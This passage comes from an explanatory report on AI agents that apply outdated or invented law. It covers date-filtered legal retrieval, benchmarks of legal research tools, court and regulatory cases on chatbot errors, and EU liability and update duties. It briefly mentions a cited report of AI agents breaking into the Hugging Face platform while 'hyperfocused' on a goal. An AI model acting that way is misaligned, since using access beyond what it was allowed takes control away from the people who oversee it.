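where $r_k$, $r_m$ and $r_b$ are its positions in the keyword, meaning and BM25 rankings. Suppose one provision comes first for keywords, fourth for meaning and second in BM25. Its score is 3/61 + 2/64 + 1/62, or about 0.0966. Another comes fifth for keywords but first in both other rankings, and scores 3/65 + 2/61 + 1/61, or about 0.0953. The first provision wins narrowly, because keywords count most. Nothing in the formula refers to dates, so the filter has to remove the wrong versions beforehand.

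Fan and colleagues trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The agent made eight attempts at each question. An attempt earned 1 if the final answer was correct and in the required format, and 0 otherwise. Training then compared each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

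If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The successful attempts get about +1.7, which makes their steps more likely in future, and the failures get about −0.6. Training also gave extra weight to the points where the agent was least certain what to write, such as whether to put a year in a search.

During training, the agent's searches with an explicit date rose from about 100 to more than 250 per step, although it was not directly rewarded for using dates. But 2,104 of the 3,584 training questions mentioned a specific year, and an agent that ignores the year will sometimes retrieve the wrong law and lose the reward.

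The table compares LegalSearch-R1 with some of the other systems tested, on a scale from 0 to 100. DeepPlanner is a web research agent, LegalDelta is a specialised legal model, and Qwen-2.5-7B is the small general model that Fan and colleagues built LegalSearch-R1 from.

| System | Tools | All seven tasks | Reciting a statute as of a given date | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalSearch-R1 | Web and dated database | 55.9 | 96.7 | 49.1 |
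| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | 50.6 | 63.3 | 48.4 |
| LegalDelta | None | 48.7 | 52.3 | 48.1 |
| DeepPlanner | Web | 39.2 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 33.9 | 36.4 | 33.5 |

Most of LegalSearch-R1's lead over DeepSeek comes from the recitation task, where a system with the text on file has an obvious advantage. On the other six tasks, which include predicting criminal charges and analysing cases, the two are almost level, which is still impressive for a model a fraction of DeepSeek's size. On six professional exams it was not trained for, LegalSearch-R1 scored 63.7, behind DeepSeek's 66.4 but ahead of DeepPlanner's 53.9.

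The paper also reports a gain of 57.7 to 80.3% in "temporal consistency". This seems to measure how many searches mentioned a date, not how many answers were correct. LegalSearch-R1 ran as many as 537 such searches, while the best rival ran 227, which is 57.7% fewer. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference entirely to training. But DeepPlanner started from the same small model and trained on the same legal questions, so the dated database probably explains much of the difference.

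In one example from the paper, a couple made a notarised will in 2002 and an audio-recorded one in 2004, the year they both died. Under the inheritance law of the time, a recorded will could not override a notarised one, whereas under the Civil Code of 2021 the latest will prevails. The agent searched for "2004 notarized will" and correctly applied the old law. But the database had also returned the 2021 rule, which the date filter should have removed, so the agent had to reject it itself.

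### Commercial legal research tools

A platform could also buy access to a professional research product such as Westlaw, owned by Thomson Reuters, or LexisNexis, the American market leaders. Both now offer AI tools that search their own databases before answering.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools in spring 2024 on 202 questions, many of them about overruled cases or recent developments. Lexis+ AI gave accurate, properly sourced answers to 65% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research to 41%, and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI to about 20%. Westlaw's tool made false or misleading statements in a third of its answers, and the other two did so in more than one in six.

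Some answers relied on law that courts had already rejected. Lexis+ AI presented the rule from *Arturo D.*, a California case on vehicle searches, as good law and cited the decision that had overruled it as support. In another answer, it described a Missouri ban on camping on state land without mentioning that the court had struck down the ban in the case it cited.

A third kind of error would get past the usual check, which is to look for a symbol marking a citation as sound. Asked about abortion law, a tool relied on *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The tool cited *Casey* only indirectly, through a later case that described it. Nobody had overturned the later case, so its citation carried the symbol.

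Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a statement from an overruled case without citing a source. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the answer first and then suppressed citations to cases flagged as bad law. If so, a safeguard against outdated cases removed the citation that could have warned the reader but kept the outdated statement. A better design would delete the statement too.

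The companies have since updated these products, and there is little independent evidence on the new versions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly, cover different tasks, and each test particular tools at one point in time.

In the most relevant recent test, *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) put 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the American states to the tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for comparing state laws. Westlaw's tool was right only 58% of the time and LexisNexis's only 64%. Westlaw's tended to answer yes whenever it found something on the topic, while LexisNexis's missed most of the laws it should have found. For 24 of the questions, the researchers asked LexisNexis's tool about three states at a time instead of all fifty, and half the answers changed.

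STARA, a research system that some of the same authors had helped build, scored 83%. The researchers checked its apparent mistakes and found that many came from gaps in the official answer key. Correcting for these raised its score to 92%. They did not check the commercial tools' results as fully, so only the 83% can be fairly compared with those tools' scores. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so it had much less context.

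Some of STARA's remaining errors involved old law that was still printed in the current code. Michigan's code contains a formula for weekly benefits that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000, and Indiana's has one for claims filed before July 2012. STARA reported both formulas, though it included their dates. A filter that checks whether a provision is still in the code would let both through, because the date limit is in the provision's wording.

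The benchmarking company Vals AI (2025) got more favourable results when it compared ChatGPT and three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with human lawyers. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four scored within four points of each other and beat the lawyers. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the 200-question test did not include the market leaders.

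### Who publishes dated law

Version filtering needs old legal texts with reliable dates. France's official site, Légifrance, lets software download every version of an article, with the dates on which it took effect and ended. Cymbler and colleagues used it to assemble 32,436 versions of French tax provisions, with dates running from 1938 to 2031. The future dates belong to changes that the legislature has passed but that have not yet taken effect. An agent with the same information about English housing law could have warned landlords about the 1 May changes before they took effect.

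Cymbler and colleagues list similar official sources in Switzerland (Fedlex), Belgium (Justel) and Luxembourg (Légilux), as well as Germany's official site. But Prior and colleagues, who needed the old German texts for their experiment, found that Germany has no public, legally authoritative, machine-readable database of past consolidated statutes (statutes with all their amendments worked into the text). They instead used buzer.de, a private website with unofficial versions. Their account of Germany is more convincing because they had to find a source that worked.

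These texts are hard to produce. De Martim (2026) explains in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* that an amending law usually states only the new wording, so someone has to apply a whole chain of amendments to reconstruct the text for a given day. If a private company makes a mistake in this work, a user who followed the wrong text cannot say that the state misled him.

A database that records dates for each provision can still be out of date. If its copy of English housing law was last updated in April 2026, section 21 would appear in June as a provision with no end date, and the filter would let it through. The official online contents page marked as current only to 13 April shows how easily this could happen.

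De Martim recommends keeping two dates for every rule, one for when it had legal effect and one for when the database recorded it. In a dispute over a bad notice, the second date would show whether the repeal was already in the database when the agent looked, and so whether the fault lay with the agent or with its source.

### What a dated database leaves unsolved

Transitional rules cause the most difficulty for the landlord with the valid April notice. If the software filters by June, it returns only the new law, and if it filters by April, it returns the old law, which does not mention his 31 July deadline because that deadline is in the transitional rules. He needs both versions and the provision that connects them. De Martim notes that a law can enter into force on one date and apply from another, or apply retroactively, so a single validity window is sometimes too simple.

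Missing dates cause trouble at an earlier stage. The Munich software looks for a date in the question, and the model that reads LegalSearch-R1's queries returns an empty list if a query contains no date. A request such as "Get my flat back" has none. Today's date is a sensible default for sending a notice but a poor one for a dispute about an old contract. Since the user may not realise that the date matters, an agent would do better to ask for it.

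A court can change what a statute means without changing its wording, so the newest text may still mislead. Tracking such changes requires a database that includes court decisions, which LegalSearch-R1's does not. Those decisions can themselves be overturned, so American lawyers use commercial services to check whether a case is still good law. These services employ teams of legal editors to read later decisions, according to *Validate Your Authority* (2026). *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a research tool whose designers decided against searching case law directly, partly because the cases it found might no longer be good law. They cite an estimate that higher courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions, and they consider automatic detection of overturned cases an unsolved problem.

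Many rules are not in statutes. STARA missed the rules on part-time work in Utah, Oregon and Nevada because they are in regulations or policy documents, and it had searched only statutes. Local rules are probably even harder to find. The German, French and Chinese databases hold national legislation, so none of those experiments shows whether an agent could find a city's licensing rule or when a council changed it. An agent that searches a national database and finds nothing may wrongly conclude that there is no rule.

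Finally, access to current law helps only if the agent looks it up. In the Munich study, the software searched the dated database for every question, while ChatGPT and Claude could choose whether to search the web. Prior and colleagues do not report how often the two models searched. With web search, ChatGPT-5.1 applied the governing version on 17% of the recent amendments, barely more than the 14% from memory, as one would expect if it seldom searched or ignored what it found. Part of the dated database's advantage may therefore come from making the lookup compulsory.

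LegalSearch-R1 also effectively had to search, because its instructions state that its legal knowledge may be outdated and forbid it to use anything it has not found with its tools. A platform could give its letting agent the same instruction, or have the software fetch the current text of the law before every notice. If the platform only provides a search tool and lets the model decide when to use it, the agent may never search for section 21, because the model can already produce a confident answer.

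## Decisions on AI systems that misstated the law or the facts

No court appears to have ruled yet on an AI agent that acted on an outdated statute. The closest cases involve a chatbot that misstated its company's policy, search summaries that contained false accusations, and lawyers who filed invented cases. Courts have mostly held the business or person that used the AI responsible, and have seldom accepted an honest belief in its output as a defence.

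### Air Canada's refund policy

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could claim a cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid full fare in both directions and applied within that period. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. A page linked from the chatbot's answer stated the policy correctly.

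Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Christopher Rivers (2024) called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on it. He awarded Moffatt interest, fees and $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fares.

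To succeed in his claim for negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its statement accurate, and that he had reasonably relied on it. Air Canada's good faith was therefore irrelevant. Proof of careful testing might have helped, but the company gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. It also claimed that its contract terms protected it, but did not produce them. A company that provided this evidence might do better.

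The chatbot misstated a company's policy, not legislation. Nobody established whether it had repeated an older policy or given an answer that was never right, but on this reasoning Air Canada would have been liable either way.

That would help the landlord if he sued the letting platform over its agent's advice on section 21, but he would have more trouble showing that his reliance on it was reasonable. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. But the landlord could have checked the platform's answer against the government's free guide, and a court might expect that of someone who lets property for money. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal, so courts do not have to follow it.

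### Google's false accusations against a publisher

In January 2026, a Google search combined the name of a Munich publisher's online shop with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google responded with an AI Overview, a summary written by its AI. The summary began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of luring customers into subscriptions and often changing its name. Google's AI had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. The first source listed, a law firm's warning about one of those companies, did not mention the publisher.

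The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form. They said a similar summary still appeared on 10 February. On 28 May, Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), granted an interim injunction against most of the statements.

German law treats a person who directly infringes someone's rights more strictly than one who only helps. Search engines normally count as helpers because they link to other people's pages, and they have to act only when someone alerts them to an obvious violation. The court held that the statements in AI Overviews were Google's own, because Google's AI had written an answer with accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages, and only Google could influence how the AI worked. The publisher did not have to prove fault to get the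 injunction, so it made no difference whether Google had acted in good faith. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) describes the theory of liability as unusual, though the falsehood itself was ordinary.

Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to blindly trust AI-generated information. The court replied that people are normally liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. German courts already take this view of newspaper headlines, because many people read nothing else. The summary made sense by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to open every link.

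A letting platform that tells landlords to verify everything its agent does would face the same objection, since landlords pay for the agent to avoid that work. But the publisher was a bystander that had not relied on the summary, so its position was more like the tenant's than the landlord's. A court could still hold that a user who seeks compensation for following a wrong answer should have checked it.

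The ruling may not last. Xpert.Digital (2026) reports that Google intends to appeal, and Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) treats it as one of two recent decisions in an emerging debate. The court also left open whether a provider has to check a summary before anyone complains about it, because Google had received a complaint. If later courts require a complaint first, providers will have less reason to look for outdated answers themselves.

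### The "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay sold subscriptions, at one point for $36 every two months, to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". Its website quoted praise that seemed to come from the *Los Angeles Times*, but a high-school student had written it for the paper's youth platform. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, accused the company of deceptive advertising.

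The FTC's *Complaint* includes one allegation about outdated law. It alleges that none of the service's technologies had been trained on a "comprehensive and current" collection of American legislation and case law, or on how to apply that law to a customer's facts. One of the technologies was a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT. The complaint also alleges that employees had not tested most of the legal features for accuracy, and that the company had hired no lawyers to do so.

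The agency charged DoNotPay with claiming, falsely or without substantiation, that its service worked like a human lawyer. The allegation about training supports that charge. The agency did not accuse the company of breaking a duty to keep its legal knowledge current, and the complaint gives no example of an answer based on a repealed law. Its examples show more basic flaws. For instance, a customer who wanted to sue for assault could describe the incident only in a short phrase, and the service then produced a half-page demand letter.

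The charges allege that DoNotPay's claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated. They do not mention any intention to deceive, so good faith was not an issue. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the charges. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and write to people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not claim that a product works like a human lawyer unless it has reliable evidence, such as objective tests by qualified people.

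The company can comply by changing its advertising without changing its product. Two privacy and technology groups had asked the FTC for more, including warnings about inaccurate legal advice and regular audits of the AI system. The FTC refused in its replies, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025), partly because it thought the ban on unsupported claims was enough. Commissioner Ferguson wrote separately that the agency was holding AI companies to the same standards of honesty as everyone else, and that Congress had not given it power to regulate AI as such.

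The DoNotPay case gives a letting platform a reason to be careful with its advertising. If the platform promises that its agent "always applies current law", it should be able to show that it has tested the agent on recent amendments. If it makes no such promise, the case has little relevance.

### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim against Nippon Life in January 2024, and the court closed the case for good. A year later she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her she could not. According to the complaint by Nippon Life (2026), she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT concluded that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. The judge denied the motion, but she filed dozens more documents in that case and a second one.

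One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.*, supposedly a 2013 decision by a federal court in South Carolina. Nippon Life could find no such decision, and when it asked ChatGPT about the case, ChatGPT gave a similar summary with the same citation. The Illinois Supreme Court decided a *Carr v. Gateway* about an arbitration clause in 2011, so the model may have attached a real name to an invented ruling. Nippon Life does not allege in its complaint that ChatGPT relied on outdated law. The rule ChatGPT used for the motion to reopen was real and in force, but it did not help Dela Torre.

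Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago in March 2026. It seeks $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. It accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, assisting her abuse of the courts, and practising law without a licence. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the suit. It argues that users are responsible for misusing ChatGPT, according to Law360's summary in *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). The case was still pending in October 2026, when Kalish (2026) reviewed it in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*.

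In this case the defendant's state of mind does matter, because to win on the settlement Nippon Life must show that OpenAI knew of the contract and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT predicts words and cannot have the necessary knowledge or intent. Nippon Life replies that the intent was OpenAI's own, shown in how it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew about the conversations because it monitors chats. Nippon Life also cites Gervais and Nay's work on persistent AI agents, and OpenAI's own report on agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, which described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. Kalish thinks OpenAI is inconsistent in praising ChatGPT's help for people without lawyers while describing it as a mere word predictor.

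Even here, a mistake of law would probably not be a defence. The complaint relies on the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. Under its rule on interference with contracts, a defendant who knows the facts that create a contract can be liable even if he wrongly believes the contract is not binding. If OpenAI knew about the settlement, it could not escape liability by showing that its model was wrong about whether settlements can be reopened.

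The licensing claim is even less relevant to outdated law. Illinois bars unlicensed people from practising law whether their advice is right or wrong, so a ruling for Nippon Life on that ground would apply equally to up-to-date advice. Kalish also points out that Nippon Life relied on an older statute written for individuals rather than the more obvious one, a 1917 Act that bans corporations from practising law.

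### Lawyers who did not check

When a lawyer's filing contains AI errors, courts can apply a clear duty that long predates chatbots. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. An argument that presents a repealed statute as current law would fail that test, as would one based on an invented case.

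The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), about an airline passenger who said that a serving cart had injured his knee. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research and cited decisions that did not exist. He said he had not realised that ChatGPT could make cases up. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000, but only after finding bad faith. That finding depended heavily on how the lawyers had defended the cases after the other side and the court failed to find them. The judge remarked that the matter would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem promptly. They might therefore have avoided a fine for a sincere mistake about the tool, but they would still have had to withdraw the argument.

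A federal appeals court described the duty more precisely in *Park v. Kim* (2024), after a lawyer cited an invented case. It held that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on, and so "confirm the existence and validity" of them. Checking a case's validity should reveal whether it has been overruled, but reading the case alone will not, because the overruling appears in a later decision.

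Lawyers who use professional research software must still check the citations it produces. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer for the plaintiff suing the insurer prepared an outline with Google's Gemini and two tools made for lawyers, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision. Colleagues at a second firm used the outline in a brief, and nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle the dispute, found the cited authorities persuasive until he looked them up. When he asked about two of them, the lawyers filed a new version that still contained other errors.

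Wilner ordered the firms to pay about $31,100. Because the individual lawyers had sincerely accepted responsibility, he did not punish them. Similar honesty could have reduced the consequences in *Mata*. The lawyers' trust in the software did not excuse the firms. Lawyers have to check the citations from a legal research tool even if they assume the tool has already checked them.

In a similar English housing case, *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the claimant's legal arguments cited five cases that did not exist. They also misstated the Housing Act 1996 as requiring a council to house a homeless person while reviewing its decision, when the Act only permits it. The barrister denied using AI. The judge ordered her and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each. The High Court later held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before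 relying on them.

These duties come with a professional licence, so they do not apply directly to a landlord or a letting platform. A court could use them as a guide to what a careful platform would do, since the platform's agent does work that landlords might otherwise give to a solicitor. But a judge might not expect a landlord with one flat to look up every citation, even if the judge would expect it of a lawyer.

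### Why outdated law rarely appears in the case reports

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at the Paris business school HEC, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material that AI had invented or distorted. It contains well over a thousand cases. Most involve invented authorities, and many others involve false quotations or real cases that do not support the point they were cited for. Very few fall into the database's category for outdated advice, which includes repealed statutes and overturned decisions.

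In the experiments by Prior and colleagues, models working from memory usually applied outdated law when a recent amendment changed the answer. This error appears less often in the decisions, partly because the experiments deliberately tested amended provisions, while most points in ordinary litigation depend on law that has not changed recently.

Another reason is that judges have trouble recognising when AI caused the error. An invented case is strong evidence of AI use, because lawyers seldom invent cases themselves. But lawyers were citing repealed laws long before AI, as the prosecutor did in *R v Chambers*. If a lawyer made the same mistake in a brief today, the judge would probably blame careless research unless the lawyer admitted using AI. The opposing lawyer would point out the repeal, the argument would fail, and the decision might never mention AI.

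Disputes over outdated law can also end before a court publishes a decision. A landlord who gets a £6,000 penalty for the June notice may pay it, and a tenant who does not know that section 21 has been abolished may move out. Tribunals and regulators see a case only if somebody recognises the error and thinks it worth pursuing. The known cases therefore show how courts respond to AI errors, but not how common each kind of error is.

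The known cases also rarely involve an AI system that acted without a person's approval. Moffatt chose to buy the tickets, Dela Torre chose to file her motions, and the lawyers presented their briefs to the court as their own. Google's summary is closest to the June notice because Google published it without anyone reading it first, but it was only text on a screen.

If an agent serves a notice that nobody has read, a court would have to examine the decision to let the agent serve notices unsupervised, because it cannot blame a person for misreading the notice or failing to check its citations. In California, AB 316 already prevents defendants from arguing as a defense that the AI acted on its own, but a court would still have to decide what checks the platform should have built in.

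## Whether developers must keep legal knowledge current

No legislature appears to have expressly required AI developers to keep their models' knowledge of the law current, though some existing laws come close. In the European Union, companies must pay for injuries their unsafe software causes, keep digital services up to date for consumers, and publish when they collected their training data. Developers' contracts promise much less. The main argument for requiring more is that it would cost less for a developer to track each change in the law once for all its customers than for every customer to track it separately.

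### Product liability in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products, whether or not they were careless. It replaces rules from 1985 and now counts software as a product. Member states have to write it into national law. According to its recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the articles, software includes AI systems and programs used over the internet, and the developer counts as the manufacturer.

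The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The text published in 2024 gave the date as 9 December, and copies of it are still online. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date, so the directive now covers products released on 9 December. An agent that learned the original text would wrongly exclude them.

England has left the EU, so the directive doesn't cover the June notice. Suppose instead that an EU country abolishes no-fault evictions in 2028, and an AI letting agent released in 2027 keeps sending the old notices. The authorities fine a landlord, and he claims the money from the developer.

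The developer would probably reply that bad advice is not a defective product, and it could cite the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had told readers to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the newspaper was not defective, because the advice was a service and the newspaper was only its medium. The reader could still sue on other grounds, such as fault. The Court was applying the 1985 rules, but the new directive's recitals keep the principle that information is not a product.

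According to MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, AI companies might use this ruling. The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for European legislation, thinks the ruling would protect them only when their software passes on somebody else's text. In *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), it imagines a social media platform with its own AI system and a user who follows a horseradish recipe with the wrong time. If the system only displayed another person's typing error, the platform is in the newspaper's position. The software is defective if the system wrote the recipe itself, or if it showed only the post with the wrong time when several others had the right one.

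On this reading, a letting agent that shows the landlord an old guide is like the newspaper, but one that drafts its own notice, or picks the old guide over several current ones, is a product that has malfunctioned. The recitals give this reading some support, because they treat a continuous supply of traffic data as part of a navigation system, and supplying statutes to a legal agent in the same way looks very similar. But only the Court of Justice can settle the point.

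The landlord would probably lose even if the Court agreed with the Institute, because the directive does not cover his kind of loss. It covers death and personal injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of private data. A fine is pure economic loss, which the recitals exclude. The European Law Institute gives the comparable example of investment software that loses its user's money. The directive also defines a defect as a lack of safety, and an agent that gets a landlord fined is useless to him but not dangerous in the ordinary sense.

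A tenant might do slightly better if the notice made her ill with a medically recognised condition such as depression, because the directive covers that kind of harm. She would still have to show that people are entitled to expect a letting agent not to cause such harm, and that the notice caused the illness. The Institute warns that causation can be hard to prove when software only prompts a human to decide. Proof should be somewhat easier when an agent sent the notice by itself.

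### When an outdated rule causes an injury

The directive matters more where the law protects people from physical harm. Suppose a country changes how often landlords must have boilers checked, from every two years to every year. A landlord's AI agent keeps booking checks every two years, and a faulty boiler poisons the tenant. She has suffered a personal injury, and she could argue that software that manages safety checks should follow current safety rules.

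A manufacturer normally escapes liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, so a developer could argue that its agent was correct when released. But the European Union removed this defence for defects due to "a lack of software updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety", as long as supplying them was within the manufacturer's control. A developer that can still update its software has that control. It also could not argue that the defect was undiscoverable, because anybody could read the new rule.

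The European Union directive's recitals expressly deny that it creates a duty to update, so a developer can leave its product unchanged and pay for any injuries. The recitals also discuss missing updates mainly as a cybersecurity problem, and a court might limit the provision to that, although the article's wording is broader. The release of a better model does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so the tenant would have to point to the boiler rule and not just to the model's age.

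A warning to check everything would not protect the developer, because a warning cannot make a defective product safe. Contract terms cannot limit what it owes the tenant either. The developer's best argument would be that it supplied only the model and the platform built the agent around it. As the maker of a component, it would escape liability if it proved that the defect came from the platform's design, for example because the platform gave the agent no way to look up current rules. If both are liable, the tenant can claim the whole sum from either.

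The directive covers software but not ordinary services, and an AI letting agent could be either. The European Law Institute would ask who is using the software, much as one distinguishes a person driving his own car from a taxi passenger. It considers who chose the software, decides when to run it, gives it instructions and checks the results. A landlord who does all this in an app is using a product, while one who hands his flat to a letting company that runs the agent is buying a service. The company might still be liable as a manufacturer if it built the agent for its own use, because the Court once held a public hospital service responsible for a defective fluid it had made for its own use. The Institute is unsure whether that ruling extends to software so closely tied to a service.

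### Updates that consumers can demand

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) requires a business that sells a digital service to a consumer to supply the updates "necessary to keep the digital content or digital service in conformity", whether or not anyone is injured. For a subscription, this duty lasts as long as the contract. To be in conformity, the service must meet the contract, be fit for its normal purposes, and have the qualities that are normal for such services and that the consumer can reasonably expect, based partly on the advertising.

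If a tenant subscribes to an app that answers questions about housing law, and the app still describes a rule six months after its repeal, she has a good argument that the app is no longer fit for its purpose. The company could bring the app back into conformity either by retraining the model or by giving it a reliable way to look up the law.

The argument is weaker for a general chatbot. A developer could reply that every model has a knowledge cutoff, so gaps in its knowledge are normal. The standard consumers can expect therefore depends partly on industry practice. As more chatbots look up current law before answering, developers whose chatbots don't will find it harder to call such gaps normal.

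A company can avoid the duty only if it specifically tells the consumer, before the contract is made, which quality is missing, and she expressly and separately accepts this. A sentence hidden in its terms is not enough. A checkbox reading "I understand that this app does not know about changes in the law since June 2025" probably would be. Customers would then get a much clearer warning than most users get now.

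The duty does not help most of the people in the letting example. The directive covers only contracts between traders and consumers, so it does not govern what a developer owes a letting platform, and it does not protect a landlord who lets flats as a business. A consumer who qualifies can ask for the service to be put right and, failing that, for a lower price or an end to the contract. Whether she can also recover a fine depends on national law.

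### Published dates of training data

EU law requires every developer of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) includes a box for the month and year the developer last collected data. The developer must also disclose whether it keeps training the model on new data after that date. It must publish the summary on its website by the time the model goes on sale in the EU.

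The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on sale when the requirement began. If a model is trained further, the Commission's *General FAQ* calls for updating its summary every six months, or sooner if the new data significantly change the summary.

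A letting platform that relies on this date could overestimate how current a model's legal knowledge is. The date covers all stages of training, including later stages in which developers adjust the model's behaviour with much less data. If a developer gathered nearly all its web pages by June 2025 and added a small set of example conversations in January 2026, the summary would show January 2026, even though the training data contained almost nothing about laws passed in autumn 2025. The separate dates for web crawling, which the template also requires, are a better guide.

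The template was designed mainly for copyright holders and others with rights in the data. Developers do not have to use it to report how well the model knows any country's law, or which version of a statute appeared in the data. They also do not have to list what a model fetches while it is working, so readers cannot tell from the summary whether an agent has access to current statutes.

California has a similar rule. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post information about the data used to train generative AI systems released since 2022, including when they collected each dataset and when they first used it. FindLaw's copy of the rule, section 3111 of the Civil Code, is current only to January 2025. The legislature has since amended the section, but the amended text in AGORA opens with the same duty and deadline. The section sets no penalty. According to the law firm Perkins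 Coie, a legislative analysis predicted enforcement through California's unfair competition law.

These rules make it harder for a deployer to claim that it did not know how old its model was. A developer can still sell a model whose legal knowledge is two years old, as long as it publishes the dates.

### What developers promise

Developers' contracts mostly exclude responsibility for wrong answers. In its consumer terms from December 2024, OpenAI offered the service "as is", did not promise accurate output, and told users not to treat the output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. It also capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. A landlord paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, far less than his £6,000 penalty. Consumer law overrides such terms in some countries, and large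 business customers can negotiate their own.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 also barred people from using its services to give tailored legal advice unless a licensed professional was involved. A platform that broke this rule by letting an agent choose eviction notices would find it harder to blame the developer.

Many developers publish their models' cutoff dates, and Anthropic gives two for some models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, its documentation listed training data up to July 2025 but "reliable" knowledge only up to January 2025. The gap exists because people keep writing about an event for months or years, so a model sees relatively little about the last few months before its data end. The gap matters for legal work because a deployer who relied on the July date would have expected the model to know a law passed in April 2025, after its reliable knowledge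 ended.

Anthropic also publishes the standing instructions that its Claude apps give the model. In 2025 these included the cutoff date and an instruction to search the web for events that might have happened since. This is useful for questions that sound like news, but a landlord's request to get his flat back doesn't mention an event, so it may not prompt a search. The instructions also apply only in Anthropic's apps, so a platform that builds an agent on the same model has to write its own.

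### The tax software guarantee

American tax software companies promise much more. Intuit, which makes TurboTax, promises to pay the penalty and interest a customer owes because of a calculation error by the program. H&R Block makes a similar promise for errors in its software, up to $10,000. Both companies update their products for each tax year, so keeping up with the law is an ordinary part of their business.

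The customer still has to pay the tax itself, and the companies do not pay for mistakes in what the customer typed. Intuit's promise covers calculations, not every statement about the law. It probably would not have covered Jiaxing Huang's penalty, because TurboTax had misstated a reporting rule but had not made a calculation error.

Tax returns are also unusually easy to guarantee. The tax authority publishes official forms and instructions each year, most customers face the same rules, and the software asks fixed questions. A company can run thousands of sample returns through the program before the season begins. The penalties are limited, since they usually depend on the tax owed. A general-purpose agent, by contrast, might be asked about any law in any country, at any time of year, in wording the developer has never seen.

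Some legal tasks are much closer to a tax return. In England, a private landlord who wants to reclaim a flat must use an official form and choose from a list of grounds, each with its own notice period. A company could test an agent on every ground and retest it whenever Parliament changed the list. The guarantee would be harder to write for a dispute over whether a landlord had behaved reasonably.

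### Who can keep up most cheaply

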